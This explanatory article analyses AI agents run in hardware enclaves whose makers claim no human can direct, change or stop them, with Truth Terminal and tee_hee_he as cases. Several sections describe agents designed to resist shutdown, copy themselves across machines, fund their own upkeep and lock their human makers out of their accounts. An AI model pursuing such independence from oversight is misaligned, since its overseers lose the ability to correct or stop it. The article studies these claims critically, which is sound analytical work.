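# AI agents in trusted enclaves that claim independence from their human operators

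## How AI agents run in enclaves, and what their makers claim

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer with tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or a social media account. Since October 2024, developers, most of them in cryptocurrency, have run some agents inside enclaves, which are protected regions of a processor or whole protected virtual machines. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter an enclave's memory. The agent generates its own passwords and keys inside the enclave, and the processor signs a report on the code it started. The developers offer that report as proof that no human can direct the agent, impersonate it, change it or stop it. This independence claim is much stronger than the ordinary statement that an agent works without supervision.

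### The agent loop

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build and study such agents, describes the loop as four steps: plan, reason, act, observe. In each turn, roughly, the program assembles a prompt from a fixed description of the agent's character, some items from a memory database, and recent events such as replies on X (formerly Twitter). It sends the prompt to a language model, usually over the internet to a company that charges for each call. The program treats the text the model returns as a command, executes it with a stored password or access token (a revocable credential that lets a program use an account without its password), records the result and starts again. With Truth Terminal, an agent that became famous in 2024, the model typed into a simulated terminal. To publish a sentence, it typed "twitter post" followed by the sentence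 in quotation marks, according to *Truth Terminal*, a forum reconstruction of the affair.

The model's weights stay fixed, as Hu and colleagues point out, so it does not learn while the agent runs. The agent's behavior comes from the description in the prompt, the contents of the memory and what happens around it. Someone who can edit the prompt and the memory can change the agent without changing the model.

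The deployer, the person or team that writes, configures and launches the agent, can normally edit everything. Nous Research is an AI company whose staff built the enclave agent tee_hee_he with engineers from Teleport and Flashbots. It lists the memory, the event loop, the tools (meaning the accounts) and the model as parts under a developer's control. A deployer could plant a false memory, add a line to the prompt, swap in another model, or log in with the agent's password and write the post. Followers on X see only the post, so they can't tell whether the deployer interfered.

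### Private keys and wallets

No company decides who can have a blockchain account, as one does for a social media account. A blockchain is a public, append-only log of transactions, and the many computers that maintain it agree on their order. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, those computers accept a transfer only if it carries a digital signature made with the paying account's private key, which is a long secret number. They check only the signature, so anyone can open an account without registration or identification, and a program can do it as easily as a person. A wallet is, in practice, software that holds keys.

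Whoever holds a blockchain account's private key controls the account, and a key is easy to copy. If the deployer and the agent both have it, either can empty the account, and the log won't show which of them did it. An agent has exclusive control of a key, password or account when only the code in the enclave can use it. This requires that nobody outside has ever seen the secret. Nous Research says this is simple to arrange for a wallet, because the program generates the key inside the enclave and never passes it to any outside service. The same key could also show which posts the agent wrote. The agent could sign each one, and readers could disregard any unsigned post, even if other people had the account's password.

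The key does not give full control of everything in the account, though. As Allen and colleagues note, Circle and Tether can freeze the US dollar-pegged crypto tokens they issue, and they do so in response to sanctions requests.

### Truth Terminal and the hidden operator

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and artist from New Zealand, made Truth Terminal by fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. It began posting on X in June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous user, inspired by its posts, created a memecoin called GOAT, a crypto token whose value rests largely on an internet joke. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin twelve minutes after Ayrey asked whether it endorsed GOAT, according to the timeline in *Truth Terminal*. The coin passed $500 million in market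 value in little more than a week, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024).

Ayrey's own statements don't support later accounts that treat all this as the work of an independent machine. Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal "independently manages its Twitter account and its own crypto wallet", and the forum reconstruction says that it posted autonomously. But in July 2024 Ayrey said that the tweets were the agent's own but that he filtered its responses before posting, "to check for isms and infohazards", as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported. In an undated interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said of his method, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reported in October that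 he modified the agent's code and could terminate it at any moment. A user-written note on X from 20 October, which the Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves, describes the bot as writing content that its human creator curated and posted.

The wallet was no more independent than the account. According to the forum reconstruction, Andreessen's money went to Ayrey's own wallet, and Ayrey said in October that he controlled the agent's wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. Daily Dot could not tell whether or how the agent interacted with the wallet, and noted that whoever controlled it had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. The newsletter amistrongeryet presumed that Ayrey had created the wallet, since a program that only posts on Twitter cannot open one. Ayrey also said the agent had built a website for GOAT and co-registered its domain name, but according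 to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*, it had done neither.

Ayrey had good reason to emphasize his agent's freedom, so his statements that it was limited deserve weight. The model probably wrote the words, and a person decided which of them appeared. The simulated terminal fits this reading, because a person can approve a "twitter post" command before it runs. It is unclear how many drafts Ayrey threw away, and his practice may have changed over the months.

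An operator can influence what a model appears to say just by choosing which drafts to publish. Language models generate text partly at random, so one prompt yields many different drafts. If one in fifty of a model's drafts praises a certain coin, an operator who generates a hundred drafts has a chance of about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one that praises it. If the operator published that draft, the decision to promote the coin would be the operator's, even though the model wrote every word. There is no evidence that Ayrey did this with GOAT, but outsiders had no way to rule it out.

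On 20 October 2024 Truth Terminal posted the word "grouops", and followers decided that only a human would mistype. The coin GOAT then fell by nearly 60 per cent, losing more than $150 million of market value, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter, because it imitates what it has read. He added that the agent wrote all its own tweets and that he did not inject messages into its prompts. His explanation is plausible, and about half of the price loss had reversed by the time of the article. But holders of the coin were trying to infer human involvement from a typo, although Ayrey had said publicly three months earlier that he filtered the posts.

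Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. It accepts that an operator like Ayrey may relay the model's output faithfully, but objects that nobody else can verify this as long as a person copies the text across or holds the password. Promising to forget the password does not help, since anyone who has seen it may have kept a copy. Followers therefore have no proof that the operator is not interfering, and no way to notice when a developer alters the agent's behaviour.

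### What an enclave isolates, and what a quote contains

The enclave is meant to solve both problems by keeping the secrets from the deployer. On an ordinary computer, lower layers of software have full access to the layers above them. The operating system can read the memory of every program, and the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, can read the memory of each operating system. An administrator can therefore extract a password or private key from a running agent. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory and keeps the operating system and the hypervisor out. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two of the main designs listed in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), protect a whole virtual machine this way, while Intel's older SGX protects a single process. Phones use similar hardware to protect biometric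 data and cryptographic keys.

Isolation covers the secrecy of the data and the integrity of the code. It does nothing to keep the machine switched on.

Nor would isolation alone persuade anyone at a distance, because a deployer could run an ordinary program and call it an enclave. Remote attestation fills this gap. It is the procedure by which an enclave proves to a distant party which code it was started with, and it works, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) stresses, even though that party cannot inspect the machine. The processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings loaded at launch. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different one.) The processor then signs a report containing the measurement. This signed report is the quote, and Nous Research names four fields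 as the most important in a quote from Intel TDX:

- The image hash, under the label MRTD. Nous Research describes it as the hash of the entire virtual machine image and the parameters passed to it. A verifier compares it with the hash that the published code produces.

- The report data, which the program in the enclave fills in itself. It usually holds some output of the program or a public key that the program has generated. The tee_hee_he agent put the name of its X account there.

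- The hardware configuration, which indicates whether the machine's firmware matches a version known to be secure. This matters because a genuine chip can have a known hole. Allen and colleagues cite ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that allowed attackers to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using software alone.

- The signature chain, which leads from the signature on the quote to Intel's public key. Without it, anyone could write a quote in a text editor.

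A wallet shows how the fields work together. Every private key has a matching public key, which anyone can see and which identifies the account. If a quote with a valid signature chain and up-to-date firmware contains the measurement M, and its report data contains the public key P, then the code behind M was started in a real enclave and put P into the quote. If a reader of that code finds that it generates the key pair itself, reports the public key and never outputs the private key, then only this code can sign for the account. This conclusion depends on someone reading the source, because the quote identifies the code but does not show whether it is honest, and a dishonest program could write false report data.

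An attestation quote that passes verification is evidence that the machine launched the approved software in a genuine enclave. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the strength of this evidence depends on the enclave's design, how up to date the verifier's list of approved software is, and trust in the chip maker's attestation service. A post by Nous Research is less guarded, calling an agent "just a sophisticated puppet" if it lacks an attestation that it exclusively owns its accounts.

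### The five parties

Five parties could have a hold over an agent, and an enclave affects each of them differently.

| Party | Role | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Writes, configures and launches the agent | Edit the prompt, memory or code; use the agent's accounts |
| Host operator | Owns or runs the physical machine | Read the memory of an ordinary program; switch the machine off |
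| Model provider | Answers the agent's queries to the language model | Refuse service; return answers from a different model |
| Platform | Runs a service on which the agent has an account | Suspend the account; reset its password |
| Chip maker | Makes the processor and vouches for its signing key | Sign a false quote |

One person or company may fill several of these roles. The makers of tee_hee_he deployed it and could also shut down the single machine that ran it. OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to language models, filled the model provider's role, X was the platform, and Intel was the chip maker. In the same post that presents the agent as "provably, fully-autonomous", Nous Research concedes that the makers could stop the machine and that they relied on OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully.

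The chip maker differs from the other parties because the proof itself depends on it. Allen and colleagues observe that nothing in the attestation protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together issuing valid quotes for a fake enclave. The server chips now in use also do not resist an attacker with physical access to the machine. Unless stated otherwise, the analysis below assumes that the chip's protection holds. A broken chip would defeat most of the independence claim, but the other four parties can do a good deal to an agent even when the chip works as designed.

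## What independence from an operator means

Nous Research described tee_hee_he as fully autonomous and, in the same post, admitted that its makers could switch it off. Whether those statements conflict depends on what "autonomous" means. Writers on AI agents use the word for at least three properties: working without a person's approval, choosing one's own actions, and being impossible for anyone to interfere with. A program can have any one of these without the other two.

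### Automation, autonomy and sovereignty

Allen and colleagues trace part of the confusion to two research communities that use the word "autonomous" differently. In work on AI, an autonomous agent acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy. People who work on blockchains use the word for smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain and run by all the computers that maintain it. Even a smart contract that follows a very simple rule counts as autonomous, because outsiders find it hard to tamper with, censor or shut down. Allen and colleagues call this execution autonomy. They judge that current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down the servers they run on.

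According to Allen and colleagues, a wallet automates an agent's trades and payments, so that a person doesn't have to approve each one, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. They are responding to companies that sell wallets for agents, which often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Conventional financial systems can provide the same automation. The advantage Allen and colleagues see in blockchain payments is neutrality, since the network can treat a program's transfers exactly like a person's.

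Hu and colleagues instead distinguish autonomy from sovereignty, which is stricter. They define autonomy as the capacity to perceive, decide and act toward goals without continuous human oversight, even if a higher power may be able to take control. A sovereign agent governs its own resources, behavior and interactions, and "no higher power can override its decisions". On these definitions, the two statements about tee_hee_he are consistent, because an agent that its makers can switch off may be autonomous but cannot be sovereign.

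Execution autonomy comes in degrees, but sovereignty as Hu and colleagues define it does not. Taken literally, their definition excludes every enclave agent, because the chip maker is a higher power. Their comparison of agent types nonetheless lists decentralized agents as sovereign without qualification, which their thirteen interviews don't support. A manager at a decentralized-finance firm said the models are not on a blockchain and the interactions happen on centralized platforms. A game developer said most of today's agents collapse if someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services. A third interviewee called self-sovereignty "the next level after autonomous", then described a system in which a single key, a group of keyholders or an organization's voting rules could govern an agent's updates. Under the study's definition, a person whose key alone can approve new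 code is a higher power.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define their term by what keeps a program going. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, is a lasting AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to stay in operation, and that makes its own plans and acts online with no person continuing to take part. They require four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
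- Resource autonomy: it can acquire and spend enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself to other machines, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can modify its behavior, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

Qu and colleagues arrange these properties into four levels of development and acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

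Under this definition, a developer could hold a copy of every password, write some of the posts himself, and still have an agent with all four properties. Only persistence limits what people can do to the agent, and it limits only shutdown. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial form of self-sovereign agent, although Ayrey filtered its posts. By contrast, the makers of an enclave agent can lock themselves out of its accounts, so that they cannot post in its name, but still be able to shut it down by no longer paying for the one server it runs on.

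### The seven conditions

Each of these definitions compresses several facts into a single yes or no. The independence claim, that no human can direct, impersonate, change or stop the agent, is easier to check in parts. It holds in full only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. Only the enclave holds the credentials. This is exclusive control, and it can hold for an agent's wallet while failing for its X account. For a wallet, one leaked copy of the key is enough to break it, and as Algithami notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), nobody can revoke a private key as they could an ordinary permission.

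2. The code that runs is the published code. Otherwise anything that readers learn from the source may be true of some other program.

3. No outsider dictates the decisions. An agent that reads replies on X is open to influence, as any reader is, and that alone does not break the condition. It fails if someone can fix what the agent does after launch, for example through a hidden input or by substituting the language model's answers.

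4. No platform can take over or close the accounts.

5. The host operator cannot override or halt the agent. Halting means switching off the machine. Overriding is subtler, and could mean restarting the agent with an old copy of its memory.

6. No one can later change the code or extract the keys. Exclusive control and a matching measurement at launch are worth little if the deployer can install a different program the next day.

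7. The agent pays for its own upkeep. A sponsor who pays the bills can stop the agent by ceasing to pay.

The conditions concern what people are able to do. An operator who has the password but never uses it breaks condition 1 just as much as one who posts every day, because followers cannot tell the two apart.

An enclave protects secrets and code, so it helps with the conditions on who holds the credentials and which code runs. It does not prevent closed accounts, a halted machine or an unpaid bill. Condition 3 requires something else, because an enclave can run the right code secretly and without interruption while relying on answers chosen by a stranger.

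### Claims that need only some of the conditions

People who praise an agent's independence often care about something narrower than the whole claim.

| Claim | Conditions it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works without a person's approval | None | All seven |
| The agent, and no person, wrote this post | 1, 2 and 3; 5 as far as it rules out overriding; 6 up to the moment of posting; 4 as well, unless the agent signs the post with its own key | Staying online or solvent afterwards |
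| The deployer cannot run off with the money | 1, 2 and 6 for the wallet; 3 and 5 as far as they stop the deployer from steering the agent | Social media accounts, protection from being halted, income |
| No one can shut the agent down | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | Published code |

The claim about money matters most to holders of an agent's crypto token. One developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that people trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning nobody will suddenly sell off the holdings. That reasoning relies on condition 1 alone. If the deployer can add a line to the prompt telling the agent to sell, or install a new version that sells, holders can lose their money without anyone seeing the key. Independence is also not enough for trust, because an agent that no one steers may still make a ruinous trade.

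The claim that no one can shut an agent down requires every condition of full independence except published code. Someone with the wallet's key can empty the account that pays for the server. Someone who can replace the code can install a program that quits at once, and someone who dictates the agent's decisions can tell it to spend everything it has. A secret program can be just as hard to stop as a published one, although outsiders would have much less reason to believe that no one can stop it.

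### A scripted bot, an ownerless contract and a dead deployer

Suppose someone writes 365 slogans and a short program that posts one a day. She runs it in an enclave that generates the account's password and never reveals it, publishes the code, and leaves no way to update it. Nobody, including her, can now post in the bot's name or change the slogans. The bot still has no intelligence autonomy, because she wrote everything it posts, but it meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 6.

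Independence from an operator should probably be taken to begin at launch, which leaves open how much the author decided beforehand. If condition 3 also counted the author as an outsider who dictates, every agent would fail it, because somebody wrote each agent's prompt. Using a language model reduces the author's control but doesn't eliminate it. An agent whose prompt tells the model to praise a certain coin every day is hardly freer than the bot with its list. Finding out how much an agent decides for itself therefore requires reading the prompt as well as checking the quote.

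A smart contract with no owner goes further. An example is a contract that swaps one crypto token for another at a price set by a formula, and whose author included no function for changing or pausing it. It has no private key that someone could steal, because the network moves its tokens only as the code prescribes. Anyone can inspect the code. No single host can halt it, and each user pays the fee for his own transaction. How well it resists interruption depends on the blockchain. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had repeated ones. Such a contract meets the seven conditions about as well as anything that exists, although it has no judgement.

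An AI agent cannot simply copy this design. A blockchain's data is public by default, so a contract cannot keep the password of an X account secret. One developer told Hu and colleagues that "you cannot run AI agents on blockchain" and considered enclaves the only workable solution. Moving off the blockchain gives the agent secrecy and enough computing power, but the agent loses the many computers that kept the contract running.

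The third example shows the difference between an absent operator and a powerless one. A deployer fixes an agent's prompt, starts it on an ordinary rented server and dies a week later. He no longer interferes, but if he left the password in a desk drawer, his heirs can post as the agent, and the hosting company can read the server's memory. Followers on X could not tell whether he had died or was just quiet. His death is a better test of condition 7, because the server will shut down when his credit card expires. Qu and colleagues base their idea of independence on much the same test, saying that a self-sovereign agent may keep operating even if its human operator loses interest or disappears.

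If the man had used an enclave and locked himself out, his death would not have changed who controlled the agent. But the agent would still be pursuing his goals. Qu and colleagues confine their analysis to agents that adapt their strategies but keep the top-level goals their developer gave them. They mention *Daemon*, a 2006 novel by Daniel Suarez in which a program with no living operator still serves its dead creator's purposes and recruits people to kill two programmers who had worked on its launch.

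### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, uses enclaves for nearly the opposite purpose. It launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026 with the slogan "Give Your Agents the Power of Autonomy". In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) describe an agent that spots a better investment at three in the morning and moves the money without asking, because its user has already set the limits. They add that autonomy "doesn't mean unlimited access", and users can cap what the agent spends per session and per transaction.

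The private keys sit in enclaves that run on Amazon's Nitro technology. According to Coinbase's *Security*, these enclaves have no persistent storage and no outside network connection, and even an administrator cannot log in. The agent runs elsewhere and never handles the key. To pay someone, it sends a request, and Coinbase enforces the spending limits before any transaction goes through. Coinbase also screens each transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the blockchain.

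So even if no human has ever seen the key, the agent still lacks exclusive control of the wallet. The code in the enclave is a signing service that signs for whoever is authorized to instruct it. Coinbase explains that, in a sister product for developers, the service checks each request against a secret that the developer holds. An Agentic Wallet is tied to an email address, and Coinbase sends a six-digit code to confirm the login, so anyone who can read that mailbox can presumably access the money. Condition 1 therefore has to cover who can cause a signature as well as who has seen the key.

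The wallets are also designed not to meet most of the other conditions. The user can restrict the agent, and Coinbase can refuse its transfers. Upkeep is the exception, because the wallets support x402, a protocol with which programs pay one another, and an agent can use it to buy its own computing and data. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) divides agents into assistive ones that only recommend, semi-autonomous ones that transact within bounded permissions, and fully autonomous ones. An agent with such a wallet is semi-autonomous on this scale.

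This design is sensible for a customer whose own money is at stake. Circle's *agent wallets* follow the same principle, with users keeping custody while agents act within spending limits. Coinbase also applies it to a separate trading product. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, the limits run on Coinbase's servers, where the agent cannot alter them, and only the account holder can change them. The account holder also bears the risk of whatever the agent does.

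## The tee_hee_he agent: locking out its makers and returning the accounts

The X account @tee_hee_he published its first post at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024. Fifty-five minutes later, two of its makers introduced it as a truly autonomous AI agent, according to a timeline by Phala, whose dstack software ran the agent's enclave. Nous Research built the agent with Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots. The agent did little besides post every 30 minutes. In this experiment, the makers wanted to give up an X account and a wallet so thoroughly that strangers could verify it. They also programmed the agent to return the X account to them after seven days.

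### A wallet key that nobody has seen

The wallet needed no lock-out because nobody had to know its private key. A program in an enclave picks a random 256-bit number as the private key, then calculates the public key and the wallet's address from it.

This works only if the host operator cannot guess the random number. Virtual machines often collect randomness from events and devices that the host controls, so a program in an enclave should use the random number generator built into the processor. The program must also keep the key out of its logs, error messages and backups.

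A key that exists only in memory disappears when the machine loses power, and any money in the wallet it controls becomes unreachable. On Intel's SGX, the usual remedy is to store the key in a sealed file, encrypted so that only the right program on the same chip can reopen it. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a smaller Teleport project that stored its Ethereum key this way. Nous Research does not say whether tee_hee_he's key would have survived a restart.

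### Taking the X account away from its makers

An X account is harder to hand over, because a person registers it and so starts out knowing the password. Nous Research solved this by having the enclave replace every credential that a person had seen. A program in the enclave operated a Chromium browser without a screen and went through the settings pages much as a person would. It took these steps:

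1. Lock the mailbox. The makers supplied the address and password of an account at Cock.li, an email service that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that this account had none and then set a new password, which it had generated itself. If the makers had kept access to the mailbox, they could have clicked "forgot password" on X and received the reset link.

2. Change the X password. The program logged in to X and set a second password of its own making. Without this step the makers could simply have logged in with the old one.

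3. Replace the linked email address. The program linked the X account to the locked mailbox. Otherwise X would have gone on sending reset links to whatever address the makers had used when they registered.

4. Delete the phone number. A phone number is another route to a password reset, so a maker whose number stayed on the account could have recovered it by text message.

5. Disconnect all apps. An app that once received permission to use the account holds an access token of its own. A script that the makers had authorized the week before would have kept working.

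6. End all sessions. A browser in which one of the makers had logged in that morning might otherwise have stayed logged in.

7. Obtain an access token. The program opened an address inside the enclave for receiving the token, logged in to X and authorized itself to read, post and send direct messages. Skipping this step would not have let the makers back in. The agent would just have had to keep clicking through the website, which Nous Research thought more likely to trigger X's checks for unusual behavior. But if the makers had obtained the token themselves and passed it in, they could have kept a copy.

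The order matters because someone who still has another way in can easily undo several of these steps. The makers could reset a new X password as long as they could read the mailbox that receives reset links. If the program had ended the sessions before changing the password, a maker could have logged straight back in. If it had obtained its own token before disconnecting the apps, it would have deleted its own permission along with the others.

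Even if the steps run in the right order, a maker could still request a reset in the short interval after the program sets the new X password and before it removes the old email address and phone number. The lock-out is complete only when every step has succeeded, and a well-designed program would check at the end that its own password still works.

The lockout would also have to cover every way of logging in. For example, X lets users sign in with a linked Google or Apple account, and the published steps don't mention such links. If the makers had linked one beforehand and the program overlooked it, they would still have had access. As the service providers, X and Cock.li also kept their own powers over the accounts.

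The makers also knew some secrets that the agent needed. Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), the README file in the agent's code repository, lists a Twitter developer account among the requirements. Any program that posts through X's API must be registered as an app under such an account, and the account's owner can cancel the app's keys. Sun and colleagues had identified this as a weakness in their own project. According to Phala, tee_hee_he's configuration file also passed API keys and other secrets to the program. The makers could therefore probably have silenced the agent by revoking a key. The keys alone would not have let them post in its name, because posting also requires the access token.

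### What the quote proves

After locking the makers out, the program requested a quote from the processor and put the name of the X account in the report data. If it had requested the quote at startup, the makers could have collected a valid quote with the name tee_hee_he in it, disconnected the machine before the browser changed any password, and kept posting themselves. A quote with the published code's measurement is evidence that the lock-out succeeded, provided that code can request a quote only after locking the makers out.

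Nous Research is not quite clear about when the program generated the quote. It writes that this happened "immediately after resetting the account password", but it also says that the program removed the phone number, apps and sessions after the password reset. Taken literally, this means the quote would prove that the password had changed but not that the later removals took place, because the makers could have cut the connection in between. Nous Research concludes that a quote with this username can exist only once the agent has exclusive ownership, which follows only if "resetting" means the whole procedure. The source code would settle the matter, although the launch post had "TODO" in place of several links for checking the build.

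A review of the code would also need to cover how the browser checks that it has reached the real X. The host operator carries all of the enclave's internet traffic and could direct it to an imitation of the site. A browser would normally detect the imitation because it lacks a valid certificate for X's domain, but developers who automate browsers sometimes turn that check off. If the check were off and the operator redirected the traffic, the program would change the password on a fake page, and the processor would sign a quote attesting that the lock-out had worked.

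tee_hee_he was probably not built on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents, although Hu and colleagues call it an ElizaOS deployment. ElizaOS is written in TypeScript, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), whereas a November 2024 listing gives Rust as the language of Nous Research and Teleport's repository. That repository, err_err_ttyl, has the same name as the program image in the configuration that Phala published. The name ElizaOS also did not exist when tee_hee_he launched. The project, previously called ai16z, adopted it in January 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). ai16z's creator reposted the tee_hee_he idea on launch day, which may be where the association began. The language listing is not conclusive, because it shows only the repository's main language and the README links to a second repository with further code, but the makers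 do not mention the framework in their own description.

### The $TEE memecoin

At 4:45 p.m. on launch day, 34 minutes after the announcement, someone created a memecoin called $TEE on Ethereum. The makers did not publish the source code until 7:19 p.m., so the first buyers could not check whether the agent was independent. Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reported that the coin's market value approached $50 million within six hours and had fallen to $20 million by the time the article was written. Phala puts the peak at $45 million.

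The makers ended the launch post by stating that the experiment and the agent are "NOT AFFILIATED WITH ANY TOKEN", and the agent's profile on X carried a similar notice. Deep Tide TechFlow was unsure what to make of this. It pointed out that the agent's first post had given its wallet address and that the launch post used a picture from an earlier memecoin, so the team evidently knew how such coins spread. It also relayed an X user's claim that the first address to send money to the agent's wallet had bought $TEE very early and kept most of it.

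The early buyer's transfer is weak evidence of a connection, because anyone can send money to a published address, and doing so is a cheap way to make people believe that a coin is connected to the agent. The transfer shows that the buyer knew about the agent early on, but so did everyone who followed the account that afternoon.

Phala's argument for the opposite conclusion is no better. It claims that anyone can easily use the attestation data to verify that the agent has no link to the coin. If the code in the enclave has no function for creating coins, the attestation quote supports the claim that the agent did not create this one. But it doesn't show what the makers or anyone else did with an ordinary wallet outside the enclave. Phala also had an interest in the matter, because its software ran the agent. There is no evidence that the makers were involved, but their denial rests on their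 word, and the experiment was supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on that.

### The release after seven days

In their README, Nous Research and Teleport list "irrevocable delegation," a technically irreversible transfer of control, as a core requirement for an autonomous agent, but they also list a seven-day recovery period for the administrator under security features. Similarly, the launch post says that the human deployer never has access to the credentials, but then describes a timed release, a rule in the code that makes the program print the credentials to its debug log seven days after launch.

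The agent posted with its access token, so it had little everyday use for the X password. It could have erased both passwords after the lock-out, but then nobody could have logged in to the account again, and if X had ever canceled the token, the account would have been lost for good. The release avoided this, and Nous Research discusses it under "Safety and Upgradeability" as a way to recover the account and to move it to a new AI owner.

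The scheduled release was a reasonable precaution for a prototype, because the agent ran on a single machine that the administrator could not log in to, and a bug could have left nobody able to access the account. But it was a weak safety measure. If the agent had posted something harmful on the second day, the makers could not have deleted the post. They could only have switched off the machine, which would have destroyed the passwords before their release unless the program had stored them in a recoverable form.

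Printing a password to a log also gives it to whoever reads the log first. One configuration in Dstack's published examples makes an application's logs public. With that setting, a stranger could have taken the account within seconds of the release. Nous Research expected the human administrator to read the log, so tee_hee_he's log was presumably private.

### What an observer could truthfully say

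In the first four hours after the agent's first post, outsiders had only the makers' claim that the program had just locked the account and that no human knew the new password. On the evening of 29 October, once the code was public, an observer who had compared it with the attestation quote could conclude that the claim was true, assuming the comparison was complete and the lock-out had no gaps.

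By 1 November, day 3, the quote was three days old and contained no information about later events. The observer could still infer that no human had the password, but only by assuming that the program had run as written, since the code kept the password secret until the seventh day. A fresh quote containing a number the observer had just chosen would have been stronger evidence, as would a message about that day's news signed with the wallet's key.

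On 6 November, day 8, the old quote still verified. The agent had had exclusive control of its X account for about a week, but its makers might now share it. Posts from the first week kept their value as evidence because X dates each post, so someone who later got the password could not backdate a new one. That person could, however, delete old posts and so change the impression given by the rest. The quote no longer supported any claim about who had written posts after the release.

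Nous Research writes that the program would print the "account credentials" but does not mention the wallet's private key. If the program never printed that key, the agent still had exclusive control of its money after it lost exclusive control of the X account.

People who relied on secondhand reports could easily miss the expiry date. The MEV Letter, a weekly digest on the Flashbots forum, described tee_hee_he as a fully autonomous agent with exclusive control of its Twitter and Ethereum accounts. Phala told its readers that anyone could confirm that no one, not even the creators, was interfering with the agent. Neither of them mentioned the release.

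### How an enclave tells the time

The inference on day 3 depends on the program not having printed the password early, and the program needs a clock to know when seven days have passed. A virtual machine often gets the time from its host. EVE-OS's *Clock Synchronization* explains that with kvm-clock, for example, the host shares information about its own clock with the virtual machines it runs. If tee_hee_he had relied on such a clock, whoever ran the machine could have moved it forward by a week and read the password in the log the same afternoon, without followers on X noticing.

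Intel's older SGX enclaves are vulnerable to this sort of attack. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, explain that the time source lies outside the area SGX protects, so a malicious host can make an enclave's clock jump or run at the wrong speed. Intel once offered SGX programs a trusted time function but deprecated it in 2020. TDX, the newer design that tee_hee_he ran on, offers better protection. Processors contain a counter that rises at a fixed rate, 2.9 billion ticks a second on the machine that Bettinger and colleagues tested. If the hypervisor shifts this counter while a TDX virtual machine is paused, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the machine resumes.

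A counter measures elapsed time but does not supply the date. According to Prisma, a software company, a virtual machine calculates the date by adding an offset to its counter, and the offset is normally set when the machine starts. A seven-day timer can still run for the right length of time with a wrong offset. If the program reads the date at launch and adds seven days, the start and the deadline are wrong by the same amount.

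A clock correction partway through would not cancel out. Many computers set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which in its basic form does not prove who sent a reply. A host operator could therefore forge a reply dated a week ahead. One of Dstack's example programs, a timelock that decrypts something only after a set time, gets the time from Cloudflare's servers through a secured version of NTP. The host operator cannot forge those replies, but the program has to trust Cloudflare.

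The host operator can still hold the replies back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, points out that protecting the contents of network packets does not prevent delays. When a program just copies the time from a reply, a delay makes its clock slow. The host operator could then postpone the release but not bring it forward. This would inconvenience the makers without weakening the claim that they were locked out.

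Delays can also make a clock run fast if the program uses the replies to measure how fast its counter ticks. Bettinger and colleagues demonstrated this against Triad, a scheme in which several SGX enclaves keep time together. Each enclave requests replies from a time server, some immediately and some after one second, and compares how far the counter moves in each case. The difference should be 2.9 billion ticks. If an attacker delays only the immediate replies by a tenth of a second, the difference shrinks to 2.61 billion. The enclave then treats that many ticks as a full second, so its clock runs about 11 per cent fast and a seven-day timer would end after 6.3 days.

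In Triad the error then spreads, because an enclave that asks the others for the time adopts any answer later than its own. A single compromised machine could push the clocks of honest ones arbitrarily far ahead. *TriHaRd* (2025) proposes a successor that better resists such attacks. Another scheme, T3E, takes the time from a separate security chip, but Bettinger and colleagues note that the chip's owner can set it to run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. At the fastest setting, a seven-day timer would run out after about five days and seven hours.

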